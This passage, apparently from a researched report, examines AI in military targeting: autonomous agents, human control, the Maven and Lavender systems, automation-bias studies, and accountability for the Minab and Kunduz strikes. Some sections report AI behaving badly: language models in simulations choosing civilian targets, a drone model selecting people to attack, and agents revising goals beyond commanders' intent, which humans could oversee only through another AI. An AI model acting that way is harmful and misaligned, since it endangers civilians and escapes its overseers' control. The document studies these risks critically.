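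- Initiative means that an agent can send a drone for another look, accept a lower level of confidence or decide whether to ask a person at all.
- Interpretation lets it draw conclusions from material such as radio transcripts, patrol reports and video without anyone first putting them into a standard form.
- Goal-directed behaviour involves dividing a commander's goal into sub-goals, then changing their order when conditions change.
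- Dynamic memory allows earlier observations and decisions to affect how the agent treats new ones.

One of her examples is an order to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent might set itself the tasks of watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then rearrange them when a new aircraft appears on radar, without needing a person to do it.

In the river sector, a commander might tell an agent to keep enemy armour from crossing before noon. The agent would have to decide what counted as "armour" and whether to block the road or attack the vehicles. It might conclude that destroying fuel trucks was the quickest way to stop the tanks, and look for those instead. Staffs make these judgements now. If they take "armour" to include troop carriers, someone can ask them why, and the brigade commander can correct them.

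Memory makes the agent's choices harder to check. The agent might attack one group of parked vehicles but not another that looks identical, either because it remembered something relevant, such as an ambush that began from a similar position, or because it made a mistake. Davidovic notes that an observer may be unable to tell which.

Her argument depends on the standard that human judgement must, at a minimum, be a significant part of the explanation for a strike. How intelligence is combined and analysed often determines which target is attacked. If an agent does that work, she argues, the remaining human judgement explains too little of the outcome.

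She considers three objections:

| Objection | Davidovic's reply |
|---|---|
| People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent | The agent's changing sub-goals and memory can leave the outcome too far from anything that its developers or commander intended |
| People can oversee the agent while it works | It processes too much, too quickly, so people would need another AI system to watch it and would be judging its performance, not the target |
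| A person still makes the final decision to strike | That person reasons from evidence that the agent has selected |

She illustrates the last reply with a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. Decision-support systems raise the separate problem of how far a final approver can make up for such omissions.

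The prosecutor example also shows a weakness in the argument. The police officer is human, and human staff already select most of the evidence that commanders see, so commanders depend on filtered evidence even without an agent. If an agent did the filtering instead, there might be no person who could explain what it left out and why.

This objection is strong against agents that replace a whole staff, but weaker against an agent with a narrow task. An agent that only reconciled two radar readings would leave staff to decide what the radar had found and whether to attack it. A force might also require an agent to submit its sub-goals for approval before it acted, much as subordinates explain their plan to a commander. People could then see a decision to hunt fuel trucks before the agent carried it out, but the agent could revise its plan minutes later. If people had to approve every revision,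 the force would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have used agents this way. She finds no public evidence, for example, that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the US company Anduril, is built around an agent. But a US defence strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for uses from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

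A cruder version may already be possible on a drone. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* describes a group of freelance developers who used an AI coding tool to work on a swarm of attack drones. In their design, a small onboard language model governed whether a drone attacked, kept observing or returned. Anthropic, which makes the tool, said the model could select targets, including people, by itself. The report describes a development project, so it is evidence of what developers are attempting but not of how such a weapon performs in combat.

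### Whether people can keep control in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept much of this and still maintain that people remain in control. Davidovic herself reports growing agreement in international discussions that people may exercise their judgement before a weapon is deployed. The dispute is over how much judgement they can exercise at that stage.

Roorda, who studied NATO's targeting process, argues that people already exercise much of their control during planning. Before any launch, staff know which targets the commander wants to attack, what is around them and how a weapon is likely to perform. If a drone cannot distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier, the specialists who match weapons to targets should reject it for a sector full of farms. They might still approve it against ships in a stretch of sea that civilian vessels have left. On this view, a weapon that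 selects its own targets is lawful when people choose the right time and place to use it.

The argument does not require human control at the moment of attack, which also seems right, within limits. The F-16 pilot above the clouds relied on earlier judgements too, made by planners. If that counts as human control, a short delay between launch and impact cannot be the whole objection to an autonomous weapon.

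But the F-16's planners had examined one compound, whereas the officer who launches the drones has examined none of the vehicles they may attack. The wider the area and the longer the mission, the less the planners' knowledge will apply to what the drones find. The search of the river sector covers 400 square kilometres for six hours, or 2,400 square-kilometre-hours. A search of two square kilometres of road for half an hour amounts to one square-kilometre-hour. A company could check that road just before the launch and reasonably expect little to change, but it could not check the whole sector.

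Roorda's approach therefore demands a lot of the people deciding whether to launch. If planners are honest about what they do not know, they will often have to choose a smaller area, a shorter time or another weapon. He shows that a force could use an autonomous weapon responsibly, but a force under pressure may make these choices with much less care.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and acts as intended. Real soldiers are subject to fear, anger, fatigue and bias, and he expects machines to eventually comply with the law better than humans do. The confirmation bias in the Kabul strike supports his description of people.

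Kramer reports a related argument that future weapons should be required to have AI. A shell falls where someone aimed it, even if a bus has just arrived, while a weapon with a camera could detect the bus and turn away. This is a good case for adding a machine's check to a human decision, but not for replacing the human check, because the two are likely to make different mistakes. In the calculation above, a weapon that turned away from a bus would be a fifth check after the other four.

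Heller's argument also leaves open how errors spread. A tired gunner may mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, but the next gunner may see the red cross. If a hundred drones carry the same software and the same target profile, they may all make the same mistake. A lower average error rate would still be valuable, but commanders would also need to know how many attacks a single error could affect before anyone noticed it.

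Defenders of these weapons also point out that soldiers have long used devices that act without a final human decision. An anti-tank mine explodes when a heavy enough object passes over it, and some homing missiles find their target only after launch. These precedents show that the law has no general rule that a person must choose each victim at the moment of attack. They also show that the danger to civilians depends on limits on what a device can attack and for how long. A missile that homes on military radar searches for a signal that few civilian objects give off, usually for only minutes. An anti-tank mine on the farm track would have destroyed the ambulance as readily as a troop carrier, and most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines partly because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

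Weapons control statuses are a closer precedent for the brigade's settings, since a commander chooses them in advance for an area and a period. In Blaze Media, Thibeau proposes that the status depend on how hard it is to tell lawful targets from everything else. He would set a permissive status for a conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, allowing autonomous weapons to attack warships there. In a crowded city such as Tehran, he would set weapons hold, which would require a person to authorise each attack. The commander who set the status would be responsible for the consequences.

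This division is sensible and makes a named person responsible for each decision. But a human crew under weapons free can still hold fire when something looks wrong, whereas a drone can only follow its profile. The river sector also falls between Thibeau's two examples, with open fields in one place and a farmhouse in the next, so a single status for all 400 square kilometres would be wrong somewhere.

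Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, reply to these arguments in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They give human control three purposes: to act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions or meets something unexpected, to keep someone accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a person makes the moral decision to use force. Planning can provide accountability, at least in part, because the officer who chose the settings can be identified. It is much less effective as a fail-safe, since planners cannot respond to events after launch.

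Amoroso and Tamburrini would make a high level of human control the default, with people selecting the targets, and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles is a good candidate for an exception because it has only seconds to react and very few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. The drones over the river are a poor candidate because ambulances and tractors use the same roads as troop carriers.

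## Approving targets that software proposes

A decision-support system proposes targets for people to approve and does not attack anything itself. Suppose the brigade in the invented river example had bought such a system for its staff instead of buying armed drones. The program combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted radio traffic. At eight o'clock an entry appears on the brigade commander's screen: five armoured vehicles, enemy, 94 per cent, with a small guided missile as the recommended weapon. The legal adviser and the operations officer have each ticked a box, and forty seconds later the commander ticks the last one.

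The brigade has kept every approval that its order required, but forty seconds does not give the commander time to ask how old the satellite pictures are or whether anyone is in the farmhouse. The score of 94 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it may only measure how closely the vehicles resemble the troop carriers in the program's training images, and the muddy ambulance has the same hull as a troop carrier.

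The commander also sees fewer alternatives, because the screen shows only the options to accept or reject a strike. In the human chain, the company at first did neither and waited until the carriers had left the farm. A commander using the software can still think of waiting, but the screen doesn't show that option, and more proposed targets are already in the queue.

A larger number of proposals makes this worse in two ways, as some invented numbers show. In both rows, 5 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong:

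| Proposals a day | Wrong proposals | Share that reviewers catch | Wrongful attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Half | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | A tenth | 45 |

The software is equally accurate in both cases, and a person approves every attack. But when the software proposes ten times as many targets, reviewers wrongly approve 18 times as many because they are more rushed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines six bills on military AI before the US Senate and finds that nearly all require some form of human control. None specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

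### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

Nobody had to review each target in 86 seconds, since many teams can work at once. The number of teams depends on how long each target takes:

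| Time per target | Team-hours for 1,000 targets | Teams working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 84 |

A large headquarters could probably find 21 teams. Many of the targets may also have needed little work that day because staff had cleared them weeks or years earlier, as they can with fixed sites such as naval bases. The American share may have been smaller than the total, since *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) credits the first day's strikes to a joint US-Israeli operation.

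The pace alone therefore does not show that anyone skipped a check. But target files go out of date, so a force that attacks a thousand prepared targets in a day must either recheck all thousand files shortly beforehand or rely on information that may be outdated.

Just Security reports that 1,000 targets was ten times what the US military could process in a day before it had its current software. If staff numbers had stayed the same, the human time available for each target would have fallen by 90 per cent. The first day was unusually busy. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

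### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. The system combines more than 150 kinds of data, from intelligence reports to satellite images, and lets staff move a possible target through the steps towards a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

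Officials have confirmed on the record that US forces used AI in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Stanley said that Maven helped US forces hit the 13,000 targets. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn court declaration that a government version of the chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows used for strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Unnamed sources told Lyngaas that Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets.

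These statements are hard to reconcile with those of a US senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting, though she wanted to know for certain (Mehr News Agency, *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*). It is not known how many of the 13,000 targets software proposed first, and how many it only helped staff to sort or track.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. Harper quotes officials who attribute the growth to the war and to commands' enthusiasm once they see what the system can do. This growth is poor evidence that the system is accurate. In early tests cited by Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. The system has changed a great deal since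 then, so those figures should not be applied to 2026, but the Pentagon has not published newer ones.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Even if that is true of every strike in the campaign, it would still be unclear how long anyone looked at the evidence and what else they could have chosen. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't resolve this either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House bill would extend those rules to mission planning and target selection.

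### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

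The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials who took part in an internal Pentagon investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. At least one intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site remained classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed it into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

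Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to the officials. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, for reasons the officials could not explain. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

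People outside the targeting staff might have noticed the school. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm, but Hegseth had since cut several of them by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials do not claim that a review would certainly have caught the error.

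The death toll varies by source:

| Source | Deaths reported |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg's investigation, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| The prosecutor in Minab, quoted in DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* | 155 children and staff |
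| Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster | 168 civilians |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by Lyngaas | At least 168 children |
| Mehr News Agency, in Iran | More than 170, most of them schoolgirls |

The prosecutor's figure is the most useful because it comes with a breakdown. The breakdown lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, which contradicts the common description of Minab as an attack on a girls' school. It also includes seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. As reports repeated the figure of 168, they seem to have changed it from a count of civilians to a count of children.

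The Pentagon has not publicly settled these questions. Its investigation began in March 2026, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

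A United Nations fact-finding mission published its finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the duty of precaution requires. The mission also saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike depends on what counts as a contribution. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no reporting shows that software decided by itself to attack a school. The original error was human, since people left an old label in a database. Staff using the same database without any AI could have bombed the same building.

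The officials claim that AI contributed through the way people relied on it. Staff who expect software to find stale information have less reason to open a recent satellite picture, which would have shown a playground. Palantir's denial is compatible with this claim, because a program can work as its contract describes while its users believe that it does more. The claim is plausible, but it rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished report. Just Security cites other reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, they might also have bypassed a warning from better software.

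### Lavender

The best-known claims that people approved targets in seconds concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI for targeting. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

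One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in such roles. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at 30 minutes a name.

According to Abraham, the army authorised officers to rely on the system about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. If 10 per cent of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this is not a count of deaths. The error rate could also be higher than 10 per cent, because one source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did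 not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would not have counted such employees as errors.

The officers also described rules that did not depend on the software. They said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that it often attacked people at home, where they were easier to find. Under these rules, even an accurate list of militants would not have protected their families.

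The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account may be partly compatible with the army's, because analysts could be required to examine each target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it. But the two accounts directly conflict over whether the system predicted who was a militant.

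Later evidence supports the officers on that point. Within days, The Guardian reported on a 2023 public talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find members of armed groups from a list of known members. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the army had used Lavender early in the war to help choose targets, although its predictions were imperfect. A New York Times investigation from December 2024 supported the claim about civilian deaths, reporting that an order at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The claims of 20-second reviews and a 10 per cent error rate are less well supported, since both still depend mainly on Abraham's sources.

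### The Patriot cases of 2003

People trusted targeting computers too much long before machine learning. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, and the battery's operators believed it was heading for them.

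A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

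On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not intend it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People had approved a false classification in the Tornado case, but here they gave an order without foreseeing that it would cause the battery to fire.

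Both crews might have been more suspicious of the computer's alarms if they had compared the number of friendly flights with the number of missiles. The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a computer that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can produce more false alarms than true ones, and a crew won't realize this if it knows only that the computer is usually right.

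### Why people agree with the computer

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. People accept an automated suggestion with too little checking, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Tornado's destruction fits the first description, and Minab fits the second if the officials Bloomberg cited are right about what staff expected of Maven.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The researchers then gave them advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. Some descriptions of the adviser led participants to believe it was highly competent, while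 others did not.

In a survey of the public, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance by making them confident in the software before they have any sense of how it fails. However, the respondents were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

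Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to the pressure of a strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Across two experiments, more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked by a symbol as an enemy or a civilian target. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind of target it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision.

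The robot's advice was random, but participants did not know this. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before hearing the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards, which is no better than chance. When the robot agreed with them, they became more confident.

The study's design probably exaggerates the problem. Participants had little to go on except a fading memory, so it was reasonable for them to listen to a second opinion, whereas most analysts can look at a picture again. But an officer who has only a one-line summary and 20 seconds to decide may not be much better off than the participants were.

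Training has not reliably stopped people in other professions from deferring to software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with suggestions from a chatbot. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. That group scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the group whose suggestions were correct. The doctors could consult other material and ignore the chatbot, just as an officer can reject a proposed target.

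People may also catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more accurate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An officer who has approved 99 sound proposals may likewise miss that the hundredth target is a school. The better software would still let fewer errors through overall, but commanders should not assume that a reviewer who caught half the old system's mistakes will catch half of the new one's.

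None of these experiments measured how often real targeting staff overrule a real system. A force could measure this itself by inserting known errors into a training queue and counting how many its officers reject. The result would be more useful than an assurance that a person is in the loop. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

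### What the software could improve

Supporters of these systems argue that they give people more time for difficult cases. If software collects the reports on a radar station in seconds, an analyst can spend the morning on the building that might be a school. Software can also compare more records than any staff could read and flag contradictions between them. It might also notice civilians whom tired people miss, such as a family crossing the corner of a drone's video while everyone is watching a truck.

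Somebody had already noticed the changes to the site at Minab, but the remark was in the wrong system. A simple program that compared the two databases could have found the conflict without analysing any images. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is an anonymous claim about a company's own product, without figures for how many errors the tool missed or how many sound targets it flagged.

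Better evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, run by Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023). In one group, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read the riskiest. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. The radiologists using the software did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 244 cancers, against 203 in the other group. This is close to what supporters of targeting software hope for, because people gave more attention to the cases that needed it.

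Medical screening has advantages that targeting lacks. Doctors can follow up a suspicious scan with a biopsy and learn whether the software was right, but a force that bombs the wrong house may never find out. An enemy also tries to fool targeting software. The language models that forces have begun to add may propose unlawful targets. In crisis simulations reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three commercial models, all since superseded, chose civilian objects as targets.

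There is little public evidence from actual strikes, and it does not favour the defence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 US raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the American analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and did not release the results of a second review.

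If Barakat's account is true, the software found something that people had overlooked, as its supporters promise it will. It then mattered whether anyone could establish who was in the vehicle. Finding more objects protects civilians only when staff use the extra information to decide against attacks as well as to carry them out.

Shabibi also examined US operations in Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased afterward, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used the software remains classified. The burden of proof is on those who claim that the software makes strikes safer, since the government holds the records that could prove it.

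How a force uses the time that software saves may matter more than the quality of the software. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Faster paperwork allows a longer review of each target only if staff do not use the saved time to process more targets.

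## Establishing who answers for a wrongful strike

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). US investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later counted 42, including 14 of its staff. No AI chose the target, and the military published much of its investigation, including transcripts of what the crew said. Outsiders can therefore trace the mistake from one person to the next and see what happened to those people afterwards.

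### How the hospital became a target

The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September. US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held a police compound. The Americans expected to stay there for a day, but by the night of the strike they had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. Afghan forces planned to clear a building about 500 metres away that had belonged to the Afghan intelligence service, and the gunship was to support the Americans.

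U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) traces the errors from the planning stage to the last shot:

| Stage | What went wrong | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nobody consulted the no-strike list, which had included the hospital for almost a year | The staffs and lawyers who reviewed the plans, although the procedure did not require them to check the list |
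| Launch | The gunship left 69 minutes early, without a crew briefing or a chart of protected sites | The air headquarters, which emailed the hospital's location but never confirmed that the crew had received it |
| First look | The aircraft had moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, so its sensor was less accurate and the right coordinates led to an empty field. The crew picked a large compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital | The crew, who did not send the ground force the coordinates of that compound |
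| Second look | From overhead, the same coordinates led to the correct building, and a sensor operator told the crew | The navigator, who did not pass this on to the ground force |
| Decision | The ground commander ordered the strike in the belief that an Afghan convoy was under fire near the target. It was 9 kilometres away and nobody was shooting at it | The ground commander, who could have asked the crew, since the gunship was watching the convoy |
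| Last minute | At 02:07 the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters | Headquarters staff, who neither acknowledged the message nor plotted the coordinates |
| During the attack | MSF began telephoning at 02:19 | Headquarters staff, who asked the crew about the hospital but did not order a ceasefire |

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw nobody do anything hostile. The sensor operator wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared the people there hostile. But the ground force's description, of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, fitted the hospital better than the real target. After that, the crew trusted the description over the coordinates. Starting at 02:08, they fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes.

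The ground commander could not see either building. His description came from Afghan forces through an interpreter, but the controller who spoke to the gunship did not tell the crew this, so they may have thought that someone on the ground was looking at the same compound.

At least 35 people had received the hospital's coordinates by email before the strike. Investigators concluded that staff at every level of command either knew where it was or should have known. Yet the people who decided to fire did not know they were looking at a hospital. Many people had the relevant information and many had some authority over the attack, but nobody connected the two groups in time.

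### Why nobody faced trial

The investigating officer, Major General William Hickman, came from outside Afghanistan, as did his two deputies. According to US Central Command's memorandum *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve punishment.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, dealt with 12 of the 16 service members disciplined over the mistaken airstrikes on an Afghan hospital, including a general. His measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. Five of the 16 had returned to the United States, including one whom Campbell had already removed from command. Superiors there issued further reprimands and admonishments and ordered reviews of whether three of the aircrew should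 keep their flight certification. WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016) confirms that none of the 16 faced criminal charges.

General Joseph Votel explained the decision at a Pentagon briefing in April 2016. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), he said that because the strike on the hospital was unintentional, it was neither a war crime nor a potential court-martial offence.

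The second part of that explanation is weak. US military law includes offences that require no intent to harm civilians, such as negligent dereliction of duty and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence. Investigators had also found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike when he had authority only for self-defence. They thought he could not reasonably have believed the convoy was under attack. The strike would have broken those rules even if the gunship had hit the right building.

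In its memorandum, CENTCOM explains more carefully that senior commanders chose administrative measures after considering that the errors were unintentional and that equipment failures had contributed. That choice may have been defensible, since a prosecutor would have had to prove the case against exhausted people who could each point to someone else's mistake. But a trial was still legally possible, even though the errors were unintentional.

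The military also judged its own conduct. Votel disciplined some of those involved while he headed US Special Operations Command, and by the time of the briefing he headed Central Command (CBS News, 2016). MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body that needs the consent of the states concerned. In November 2015, MSF reported that neither the United States nor Afghanistan had consented. The request was still unanswered when the US findings came out, according to MSF's *Kunduz*.

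### What each legal route must prove

Courts and armed forces can hold someone responsible for a wrongful strike in several ways, and evidence that is enough for one may not be enough for another.

| Route | Who answers | What someone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | Whoever carried out, ordered or assisted the crime | The forbidden act, and the state of mind that the crime requires |
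| Command responsibility | A superior of the person who committed the crime | A subordinate's crime, control over that subordinate, actual or required knowledge, and a failure to act |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law that is attributable to the state |
| Military discipline | A member of the force | A broken order or rule, or a neglected duty |

Individual criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew and intended, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both knowledge and intent. An officer who mistakes a hospital for an enemy headquarters normally lacks the intention to attack a hospital, even if the mistake was careless. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime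 of attacking civilians. Under that standard, it would have mattered whether anyone involved in the Kunduz strike recognised a serious risk that the compound was the wrong one and went ahead regardless.

Command responsibility covers superiors who let subordinates commit crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches of the law, report them and, where appropriate, punish them. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse a superior who knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded this, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a somewhat different test for military commanders, who can be liable if they "should have known" in the circumstances. The difference matters if a commander never opens reports containing a warning. The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller,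 in *Command Responsibility* (2021), argues that commanders must look for reasonably available information, so leaving the reports unread would not protect them from liability.

Investigators of the Kunduz strike also used the words "should have known", but they were referring to whether commanders should have known where the hospital was. To establish command responsibility, a prosecutor would have to show that a superior should have known that subordinates were committing a crime or about to commit one. Once the military had decided that the errors did not amount to a war crime, superiors could not be held responsible for a crime by their subordinates.

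Superior orders are a possible defence, not a separate kind of liability. Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, subordinates can use it only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The person who gave the order can still be liable. Before firing at Kunduz, the crew asked which rule authorised the strike, and the controller cited collective self-defence. A crew member on trial could have used that answer to argue that they did not know the order was unlawful, but the argument would have been less convincing from anyone who could see that the convoy was 9 kilometres away and safe.

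Holding the state responsible avoids much of the difficulty of choosing among individuals. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so a claimant need not show which of 16 people made the decisive error. The claimant must still show a breach, because not every mistaken attack is unlawful. Campbell concluded that some personnel at Kunduz had not complied with the law of armed conflict, which would have helped such a claim. Finding a court would have been harder, since families usually cannot bring a case directly against a foreign state in an international court, and domestic courts often grant states immunity. The United States instead made condolence payments, which are not an admission of legal liability. Press reports at the time put the payments at about $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury.

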